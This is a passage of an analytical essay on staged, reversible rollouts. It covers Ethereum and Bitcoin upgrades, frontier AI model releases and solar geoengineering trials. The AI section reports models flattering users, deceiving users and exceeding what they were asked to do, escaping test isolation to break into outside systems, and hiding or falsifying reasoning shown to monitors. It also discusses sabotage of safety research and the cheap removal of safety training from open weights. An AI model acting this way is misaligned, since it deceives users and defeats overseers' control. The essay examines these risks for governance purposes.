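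The trials of Pectra in 2025 went much worse. When developers upgraded the Holesky test network on 24 February, three widely used programs had the wrong address for the contract that collects validators' deposits there. Most validators ran one of the three and voted for a block that the correctly configured minority rejected. They couldn't simply switch to the minority's chain, because Ethereum penalises validators who vote for conflicting histories. Holesky took about two weeks to start finalising blocks (making them permanent) again. The Sepolia test network, upgraded on 5 March, had a different fault involving its unusual deposit contract.

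The main network had the right address and an ordinary deposit contract, so neither fault threatened it directly. Counting the faults found would therefore overstate how useful these trials were. But Holesky also showed how hard it is to recover when most validators run software with the same error, which could also happen on the main network.

The failure also left so many validators waiting to leave the Holesky test network that nobody could properly test Pectra's changes to the way validators exit. Developers built a new test network, Hoodi, upgraded it on 26 March, and watched it for six weeks. Pectra went live on the main network on 7 May, about a month later than tentatively planned, without a similar failure.

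### Bitcoin and quantum computers

Ethereum's users lost little by waiting another month for Pectra, because the old rules still worked. Delay could do more harm to Bitcoin's users, because its current rules may become unsafe while people are still debating new ones.

Bitcoin owners spend their coins by signing with a private key, and the network checks the signature against the matching public key. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do so with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The coins most at risk are those whose public keys are already visible on the ledger, including many of the oldest coins and those at reused addresses. Common estimates put these at a quarter to a third of all bitcoin.

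One proposal in the 2026 debate, BIP 360, would add a type of address that keeps the public key off the ledger until the owner spends the coins, and that could later support quantum-resistant signatures. Owners could move to it one at a time, so this part of the change could happen in stages. A companion plan by the developer Jameson Lopp and others would add deadlines. About three years after the new addresses became available, the network would reject payments to the old ones. Two years later it would reject the old signatures, which would freeze any coins that had not moved.

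Opponents consider this confiscation, since some owners will be ill, in prison or unaware of the deadline. Supporters reply that coins left unprotected will go to whoever first builds a machine that can take them. Either outcome would be permanent, and the network must end up with one of them or a compromise.

The usual rule of pausing a rollout until the numbers improve works badly here. Anyone could see on the ledger how many coins had moved, but not why the others hadn't. Their owners might be slow or dead, or might have lost their keys. If the network waited for 95 per cent of coins to move, it might wait forever, because lost coins alone could exceed 5 per cent. Bitcoin's ledger also lists roughly 170 million separate holdings, and the network handles about half a million transactions a day. If each holding needed its own transaction, moving them all would take about 340 days, even if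 the network processed no ordinary payments.

Suppose that agreeing on a plan and moving the coins takes seven years, and that there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a machine able to steal them. The chance that the machine arrives first is

1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 19 per cent

If developers wait two more years before starting, the risk rises to 24 per cent. The wait is worthwhile only if it reduces another equally serious risk by about five percentage points.

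The best candidate for a reason to wait is the risk of adopting a flawed replacement. Rainbow was a finalist in the United States government's competition for quantum-resistant signatures when, in 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break it in a weekend. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Bitcoin's chosen scheme has such a flaw, two years of further study would need about an even chance of finding it to justify the delay. Developers could reduce this risk without waiting by requiring both an old and a new signature, so that a thief would have to break both, but this would take up more space on the ledger. A signature under ML-DSA, which the government standardised in 2024, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Bitcoin's most compact kind.

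Developers can also decide on each step separately. Adding new addresses takes nothing away from people who keep the old ones, and it starts the slow part of the work. Freezing coins is the major commitment, and developers can leave that decision until they know more about both quantum computers and the new signatures.

### What early stages miss

Some faults appear only at full scale. In May 2023, eight months after the Merge, Ethereum twice stopped finalising blocks, first for about 25 minutes and then for just over an hour. Two widely used programs had become overloaded while processing validators' votes that referred to old blocks. The main network had far more validators than at the Merge, so even a perfect rehearsal in 2022 might have missed the problem. Shadow forks reproduce the size of the ledger, but they run on a few machines controlled by one team.

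A stage must be long as well as large to reveal harms that develop slowly. After Ethereum's Merge, many validators began to get their blocks from specialised builders through intermediaries, some of which left out transactions that fell under American sanctions. By November 2022, the intermediaries that did this were handling more than 70 per cent of new blocks on some days. The share later fell, and people disagree about how much harm the omissions did. A test network could not have produced this result however long it ran, because its coins are worthless and nobody imposes sanctions on them.

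Attackers also have little reason to reveal a method on a test network when they can profit from it later. Pectra let ordinary accounts delegate control to a program, which was meant to make them more convenient for honest users. Within weeks of the launch, the trading firm Wintermute found that most of these delegations were to copies of the same code, written to sweep money out of accounts whose keys had leaked. Developers can offer rewards for finding such uses in advance, but people who would rather steal the money will not claim them.

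Each stage can also make it harder to stop. From December 2020, prospective validators had to lock up ether that they could not withdraw until April 2023. By the time of the Merge, they had deposited more than 13 million ether in a system that had not yet taken over the network. If developers had abandoned the plan, they would have had to find a way to return that money, so the decision was already hard to reverse when the last rehearsals tested it. ICANN could stop its 2017 key change two weeks before the planned date because every resolver still had the old key and nobody had to give anything back.

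## Staged release of frontier AI models

An AI developer can usually reverse a model's release until it publishes the weights, even if millions of people already use the model. Most frontier models never reach that stage, and those that do may go through four other stages first.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers and automated tests | Stop the run, delete the model | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
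| Internal use | Staff | Withdraw access, restore altered files | Leaked secrets, tampering that nobody finds |
| Limited partners | Chosen organisations | Close their accounts | What partners learned or built with it |
| Public interface | Anyone who signs up | Block users, add filters, restore an older version | Harm already done with its answers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Stop offering the file | Every copy already downloaded |

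### What a developer can take back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and three days after the update OpenAI began restoring the old one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had instead trusted a small trial showing that users liked the new answers.

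Withdrawing a model becomes harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Model weights are an ordinary computer file. After publishing it, a developer can remove the file from its own website, but it can't find, correct or delete copies on other people's machines, or block anyone from using them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the file online, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down. Sharing weights with a few partners is therefore much closer to publishing them than sharing only access to the model is.

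People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training can undo this. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Whoever runs the weights can also leave out any filters that the developer runs alongside a hosted model.

Before publishing weights, a developer needs to test the most dangerous version that outsiders could make from them. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had postponed the release for more safety tests, knowing that outsiders would be able to run the model on their own infrastructure (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*). Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained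 the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI published the weights that August. The test was sensible, but it could cover only the training methods known at the time, and anyone who later finds a better method can apply it to the published weights.

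Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may protect for longer than teaching a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats before training. Their models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, but could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt.

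### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt to publish a model's weights gradually. GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing from its opening words, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company trained four versions and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. It released the 355 million parameter version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November.

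Outside researchers used the pauses between releases to study the larger versions before the public had them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the results. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of the models' writing on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The largest version's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the 774-million version, which was a good reason to release it. However, a centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

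OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but most of the texts such a detector flags could still be human-written. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, and one text in 100 is machine-written, only about 16 per cent of the texts it flags are machine-written.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. But it had observed only the smaller models, over nine months, and people who wanted to misuse GPT-2 may have been waiting for the full version or may have escaped notice. Machine-written text became common on the internet only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the 2019 stages couldn't have revealed much about its effects. Each stage was also irreversible. If the May version had proved harmful, OpenAI could have held back the larger ones, but it could not have recalled that one.

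In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of OpenAI's full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. From then on, by withholding its own weights, OpenAI could prevent only the harm they would add to any caused by the students' version.

### Partners before the public

In April 2026 Anthropic gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had a specific danger in mind, whereas OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model might do.

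Anthropic describes the decision in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before most staff could use the model. Reviewers checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. After seeing what the model could do in cybersecurity, Anthropic decided to release it to a small number of partners, for defensive work only.

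Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was one of the services that hosted the model. It limited access to an initial list of approved organisations, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for people who maintain widely used open-source software (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). This gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A limited release like this tests the model and also reduces the harm that a wider release could do later.

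According to the system card, Anthropic's decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The decision looks sensible, but Anthropic's formal rules did not require it, and an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

Anthropic's later releases, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, show how much flexibility a developer keeps by holding on to the weights. The company extended the partner programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Access to the next version, Mythos 5, stopped for a time and then resumed for some American organisations with the US government's approval. Anthropic built the Fable models for general release, with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. The public's Fable 5.2 and the approved partners' Mythos 5.2 are the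 same underlying model and differ only in what their safeguards allow.

### A review before each step

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

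During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. It trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large increase in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors would notice if it didn't. One test replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have handled it. Like Ethereum's replays of old transactions, this test can't include what people will do with the new version.

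Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the alerts raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI lost little, since the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November. The case shows that the company will sometimes hold a model back at the last moment. As with any rejected option, though, nobody will learn whether the decision was right.

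### How judgment enters the decision

These reviews depend on human judgment as well as test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI must not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

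Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can itself require judgment. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cybersecurity abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, as its *Path to Astra* explains.

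Acting before the evidence was conclusive makes sense when safeguards impose a small loss compared with the harm they could prevent. If effective safeguards impose a loss of 1 and a critical model without them would cause a loss of 60, the safeguards are worth having once the chance that the model is critical exceeds one in sixty. A panel that waited until it thought the model was probably critical would act far too late.

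Judgment matters more as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the tests could no longer measure how capable it was. The company had to rely more on noisy trends and on staff reports about the model, which can be badly wrong. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of major research contributions by the model "have not held up". Anthropic could have asked the same employees to forecast what a closer inspection would find, then scored their forecasts against the result.

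A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigor of those industries, because new abilities appear at each level of capability. A safety case makes the reasoning behind a judgment visible, so reviewers can challenge one step without having to dispute the whole conclusion. But any probability it arrives at still assumes that the argument is sound, which is the weakness Ord and colleagues found in reports of tiny risks.

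Who reviews the argument also matters, since a company's own staff have reasons to want a launch. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Estimates of what a release could do

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but a release decision also depends on how much harm is likely to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

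| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% a year |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% a year |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% a year |

On these figures, the new ability without safeguards adds 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The safeguards would remove most of that increase. They include keeping such models proprietary, protecting them against misuse, and requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The last estimate is therefore directly relevant to whether to publish weights, though it doesn't separate the benefit of withholding them from that of the other safeguards. It also measures the risk once the ability exists, not the risk that one company's release would add. If similar weights are already public, another set may add very little.

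Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but tests that the institute ran with the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' risk estimates could still be reasonable, but a committee that had combined them with the predicted dates would have thought it had years to prepare.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) link risk to test scores more directly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and split each into steps. Experts in a Delphi study, along with language models simulating experts, estimated how a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A computer simulation then combined these estimates. A developer with such a model can update its risk estimate when a new system scores higher,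 without reconvening the panel. The weak point is the link between scores and damage, which is a guess. The simulated experts may also make the same mistakes as one another.

### Whether the early stages are safe

All these reviews are most valuable if little can go wrong before the public gets access. That assumption is fair for misuse by customers, because a few hundred employees or partners are easier to watch than millions of strangers, but it is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

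Models at this stage often have fewer safeguards than public versions, because their safety training is unfinished or because testers need to see their full abilities. They may also have more access. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview examines the danger that a model could use its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. This would corrupt the evidence that reviewers need at the next step.

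The earlier formula for small trials shows how much this matters. Employees are such a small share of future users that internal use seems to carry almost none of the possible harm. If it also exposes half of the serious faults, it raises the value of the example plan from 3 to nearly 6. But if the worst outcome is sabotage of the developer's own systems, internal use might carry half of the possible harm, and the plan's value would rise only to 4.5. That halves the benefit of the internal stage and gives developers good reason to test before it as well as during it.

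Anthropic's 24-hour review was a test of this kind, and rare behaviour is hard to catch in so short a time. If reviewers had watched 10,000 independent tasks without seeing any sabotage, the 3/n bound would still have allowed a rate of about one in 3,300. The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same whether or not people are watching. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. If that is right, a stage with no observed sabotage is weaker evidence of safety than the number of tasks suggests.

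Mills reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Staff have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones. Mills draws on more than two dozen sources, but readers can't tell from the account how common each view is. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

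Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't sign up for it, and OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But outsiders can't find its faults, defenders can't use it to fix their software, and the company gains abilities that nobody else can check. The policy makes sense as a way to gain time if the company also restricts what the model can do internally, because otherwise the model keeps the access that makes sabotage possible.

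### When one developer is enough

The AI industry can be reckless even if each company reviews its releases carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each judges whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if even one of them judges it to be good, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

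Suppose that five developers can each publish weights with a certain dangerous ability, and that one publication is enough to cause the harm. If each wrongly judges publication safe with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Each of the five developers is right 90% of the time, but the group is wrong about 40% of the time. Shared evidence lowers the group's error rate. If half of each developer's errors come from a common test that misleads all five at once, the rate falls to about 28%, which is still nearly three times that of a single developer.

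A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. To bring the group's risk back down to 10 per cent, each of the five must cut its own chance of error to about 2.1 per cent. A developer can also treat the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose it starts out thinking that publication is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each company's judgment is right 90 per cent of the time. If it judges publication safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is wrong. But rivals may be holding back because they have no model ready or prefer to sell access, in which case their restraint is weak evidence about safety.

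The developers could instead decide together. If publication needed the agreement of three out of five, a dangerous release would go ahead less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance to one in 100,000, but if each developer wrongly judges a safe release dangerous with probability 0.1, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time. A majority vote is the better rule when publishing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are about equally harmful. When publication is irreversible and a refusal can be reconsidered next year, there is a good case for requiring four votes or even five.

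The companies still decide separately. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both could have been right, since they were judging different models and safeguards. A developer may also know things about its own model that its rivals don't, which is a reason not to put every decision to a vote.

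A common standard, agreed in advance, would be easier to apply than a vote on each model. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards and to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. But competitors that agree to withhold products may breach competition law, and they have commercial reasons to interpret a vague standard leniently. Governments could help with both problems by setting the standard themselves, though they would need staff able to judge the evidence.

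Any such agreement also has to include nearly everyone who could publish. If five developers reduce their combined risk of a dangerous release to 10 per cent, but a sixth stays outside the agreement and keeps its old error rate, the overall risk rises to 19 per cent. If the sixth publishes weights, the other five can't withdraw them.

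## Reversible trials of solar geoengineering

Scientists could test solar geoengineering by releasing a small quantity of particles into the stratosphere, watching what happens, and stopping if it goes badly. Such a trial seems reversible because the particles, unlike published model weights, disappear by themselves within a few years. A small trial can show how the particles behave, but a trial that shows how the climate responds would have to be so large and last so long that many people would call it a deployment.

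### How the cooling works and how it ends

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where the gas turns into droplets of sulfuric acid that reflect some sunlight to space. Volcanoes do this too. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 20 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5 °C for a year or two. The US National Academies found substantial evidence, from models and eruptions, that injection can cool the globe, but large uncertainty about how much and about how it would affect particular regions.

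The droplets stay up for about a year on average, so lasting cooling requires injecting more gas every year. The greenhouse gases stay much longer. Injection hides the warming they cause but does not remove them or stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Suppose a programme has run for forty years and is hiding 1 °C of warming. If it suddenly stops, much of that warming arrives within years instead of decades.

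Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, estimate that the hiding effect would disappear within one to three years of an abrupt halt. Yahav and Spector work for Stardust, which develops reflective particles, but this estimate does little to promote their use. Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009), in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, describe simulations in which a sudden stop briefly warmed the planet more than ten times as fast as it was warming at the time.

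How reversible a programme is depends on how much warming it is offsetting. After a single season's release, people can stop and wait for the droplets to fall. After decades of heavy use, they can stop safely only by cutting injections slowly while greenhouse gas levels fall or societies adapt. If the programme has a serious side effect, they have to choose between tolerating it for longer and letting the planet warm quickly. If emissions never fall far enough, the programme could become what Blackstock and colleagues call "a permanent bequest to future generations".

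This commitment point has no specific date, because the programme becomes a little harder to leave each year. A war or a financial crisis could end it abruptly, even if every government wanted to phase it out slowly.

### Why small trials reveal little about climate

Global temperature varies from year to year without any intervention, partly because of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. A trial has to cause a change that stands out from this noise. If S is the cooling it causes, σ is the usual size of the yearly variation, and N is the number of independent years of measurement, then

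signal-to-noise ratio = S√N/σ

If a trial cools the planet by 0.05 °C and σ is 0.15 °C, the ratio after one year is only 0.33. Reaching a ratio of 2, at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation, takes 36 years. Doubling the cooling to 0.10 °C shortens this to nine years, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the cooling.

In current models, each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide injected per year cools the planet by 0.07 to 0.17 °C. The weaker trial would therefore need roughly 300,000 to 700,000 tonnes a year for 36 years. The stronger trial would need twice as much a year for nine years, or half as much in total. But its yearly effect on the climate, including any unexpected harm, would also be twice as large.

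Blackstock and colleagues make a similar calculation, writing the signal as F/Λ, where F is the reduction in absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre and Λ, about 2, converts it to degrees. A worldwide reduction of 0.5 watts gives a signal of 0.25 °C. With σ at 0.1 °C, the ratio is 2.5 after one year and passes their standard of 3 in the second. They consider this time a lower limit, since the calculation ignores how slowly the oceans respond and the warming that greenhouse gases cause during the trial. The trial would need about 0.7 million tonnes of sulfur in the stratosphere throughout.

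Confining the trial to one region makes detection much harder, because winds carry heat in and out. By their rough figures, the same reduction over part of the tropics would cool that area by about 0.025 °C, against natural variation of 0.3 °C. Reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 would then take about 1,300 years.

### Detection in climate models

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, looked for the fastest useful test. They proposed switching the cooling on and off at regular intervals and looking for climate changes that follow the same cycle, which are easier to distinguish from gradual global warming. To estimate the size of these changes, they ran 500-year simulations in a UK Met Office climate model, varying the sun's strength slightly in cycles of 2 to 64 years.

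For a test that reduces absorbed sunlight by up to 1 watt per square metre, about a quarter of what would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, their signal-to-noise ratios imply these waiting times:

| Response to measure | Years until the typical error is 50% | Years until it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 37 | 147 |
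| Rainfall in India | 55 | 219 |

A test at half the strength would take four times as long, but a weaker test can still rule out some surprises. After a decade at 0.4 watts, scientists could be 90 per cent confident that the temperature response to full-scale cooling was no more than 1.5 °C above their estimate. This bound is loose, since the full response was thought to be between 1 and 3 °C.

Short tests can also mislead. Land cools faster than the sea, and monsoon rains depend on the temperature difference between them. In the model, for each degree of global cooling, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much in a two-year cycle as in the long run. A brief trial could therefore make the monsoon look more vulnerable than it is. It would also miss slow changes, such as shifts in ocean currents.

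MacMartin and colleagues studied a full deployment instead, in *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2019). They used 20 simulations of aerosol injection to build a simpler model of the climate's response, then applied it to a scenario in which injection holds warming at 1.5 °C, which requires 1.7 °C of cooling by the end of the century. They asked how long it would take to notice that this climate differed from one kept equally cool by lower greenhouse gas levels. For average global rainfall, the signal-to-noise ratio passed 1 after 11 years. For the local balance between rainfall and evaporation, it reached 1 by the end of the century on only 30 per cent of land.

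Supporters can take this as good news, since a side effect smaller than normal weather variation may do limited harm. But it also means that a country that suffers several droughts during a deployment may never find out whether the injections caused them. Its government could blame the programme without proof, and the operators couldn't prove that they weren't responsible.

Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, asked when people could tell which injection strategy was under way. In their simulations, injection starts in 2035 and lowers warming from about 1.5 to 1.0 °C over ten years. The five strategies reach the same global temperature but inject at different latitudes, from the equator to 60 degrees north and south. Petchetti and Visioni trained a statistical classifier on temperature,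 rainfall and sea ice from two simulations of each strategy, then tested it on single years from a third.

The strategies became distinguishable 8 to 14 years after deployment began, depending on which measurements the classifier used. At its peak, the best version of the classifier was right in 13 of 15 cases (87 per cent), compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Global temperature alone could not distinguish the strategies, because they were all designed to produce the same temperature. The dates are approximate, because all the simulations came from one climate model and changing one setting of the classifier moved the date by up to six years.

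Easier questions can be answered sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite a study by Labe and colleagues in which a classifier could detect after about five years whether injection was happening. Another, by Dong and colleagues, took about two years to identify which of seven latitudes a country acting alone had chosen for injection. In a doctoral thesis, Lo found that the global cooling from injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year was detectable within ten years, though this depended on the method used to filter out noise.

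All of these waiting times are counted from the start of cooling. In Petchetti and Visioni's simulations, the programme would reach full strength, masking at least half a degree of warming, at about the time governments learned which pattern of regional effects it was causing.

### When a test becomes a deployment

MacMynowski and colleagues were answering a claim, published in *Science* in 2010 by the philosopher Martin Bunzl and others, that nobody can test geoengineering without carrying it out at full scale. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes Bunzl's comparison with medicine, where researchers can try a vaccine on one person without endangering anyone else. Nobody can build a scale model of the atmosphere or close off part of it, so Bunzl concludes that people would have to go directly from computer models to the whole planet.

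MacMynowski and colleagues reply that the climate responds roughly in proportion to the amount of cooling. In their model, a small reduction in sunlight had nearly the same effect per watt on global temperature as one four times as large, so a partial test can reveal something about the full programme. Local rainfall responded less proportionally. The cooling from the particles is also less proportional to the amount of gas released. When new gas enters air that already contains droplets, some of it condenses on them, and the larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. A first release into clean air therefore cannot show how well later releases will work.

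They largely give way on the name. They write that a test big enough to detect worldwide could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment", and that scientists could carry it out during the early stages of a real programme. The two sides therefore agree that a conclusive test of the climate's response would affect everyone, but disagree about whether a partial answer is worth having.

A better criterion for reversibility is whether people could still stop the trial. Reducing absorbed sunlight by a steady 1 watt per square metre for twenty years would hide about half a degree of warming, which would return if the trial ended. By then, employees, suppliers, and governments would also rely on it. An on-and-off trial would be easier to end, since its operators would already be stopping every few years. But each change would disturb the monsoon more than steady cooling would, and hundreds of millions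 of farmers would bear that risk to make the measurement clearer.

### A plan in four phases

In September 2026, Reflective, an organisation that funds research on reflecting sunlight, published the *SAI Research Roadmap*, a four-phase plan for gathering evidence before anyone cools the planet.

| Phase | Main new evidence | Time | Cost | Cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory work, past eruptions | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
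| 1 | How particles form and grow after small releases | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | How winds spread particles from large releases | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| 3 | Deliberate cooling, with monitoring | Ongoing | No estimate | No estimate |

The first three phases together would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to about $1.36 billion. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) calls ten years and $370 million lower bounds, which assume that funding arrives soon and that teams work in parallel wherever they can.

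Gruener describes the Phase 1 releases as totalling roughly 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. Reflective's *Methodology* gives about 10 tonnes for each of several flights. Either amount is tiny, since releasing 10 tonnes every year would cool the planet by about a millionth of a degree. Phase 2 would release about 250 tonnes a day, or 25,000 tonnes in a season. Repeated every year, that would cool the planet by two to four thousandths of a degree, and by the formula above, the cooling would take at least 5,000 years to detect.

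Aircraft and satellites can detect the particles in the clean air of the stratosphere long before their cooling effect can be distinguished from normal variations in the weather. Both experiments are therefore well suited to finding out how much sunlight a given amount of gas would block, though Reflective doesn't intend either to measure the climate. Both are also reversible in the ordinary sense.

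### Where the 25 per cent and the two-thirds come from

The percentages describe uncertainty about efficacy, the cooling per tonne of gas. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI* measures this uncertainty by how far climate models disagree. Four recent models give similar figures, 0.10 to 0.12 °C per million tonnes a year, because the models in which a tonne of gas blocks more sunlight also cool less for a given amount of sunlight blocked, and these differences cancel out. Reflective sees little physical reason for this pattern, so it combined each model's figure for sunlight blocked per tonne with every model's figure for cooling per unit of sunlight blocked. The middle 80 per cent of the 16 results ran from 0.07 to 0.17 °C.

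Reflective then attributed 54 per cent of the variance, a measure of spread, to how much sunlight the particles block and the other 46 per cent to how the climate responds. Particle size accounts for 74 per cent of the sunlight-blocking share, or about 40 per cent of the total.

The Phase 1 experiment could follow the particles for about a month. Using simulations of the Pinatubo eruption, Reflective attributed 20 per cent of the uncertainty about size to processes involving small particles, which it assumes the experiment would settle. It attributed the remaining 80 per cent to large particles, and assumes the experiment would settle half of that. The estimated reduction is therefore

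0.40 × (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.24

The "half" is a subjective estimate by Reflective's scientists, who warn that the plume may thin out too quickly for anyone to measure the large particles. The reduction would be 8 per cent if the experiment revealed nothing about those particles and 40 per cent if it revealed everything.

The two-thirds figure comes from a different comparison. When three older models simulated the particles, their estimates of efficacy ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 °C. When scientists instead dimmed the sun by the same pattern in each model, so that differences between particles no longer mattered, the equivalent range was 0.07 to 0.09 °C, which is two-thirds narrower. Reflective treats this reduction as an upper bound because the older simulations injected gas at the equator, where the models disagree more about where the particles go.

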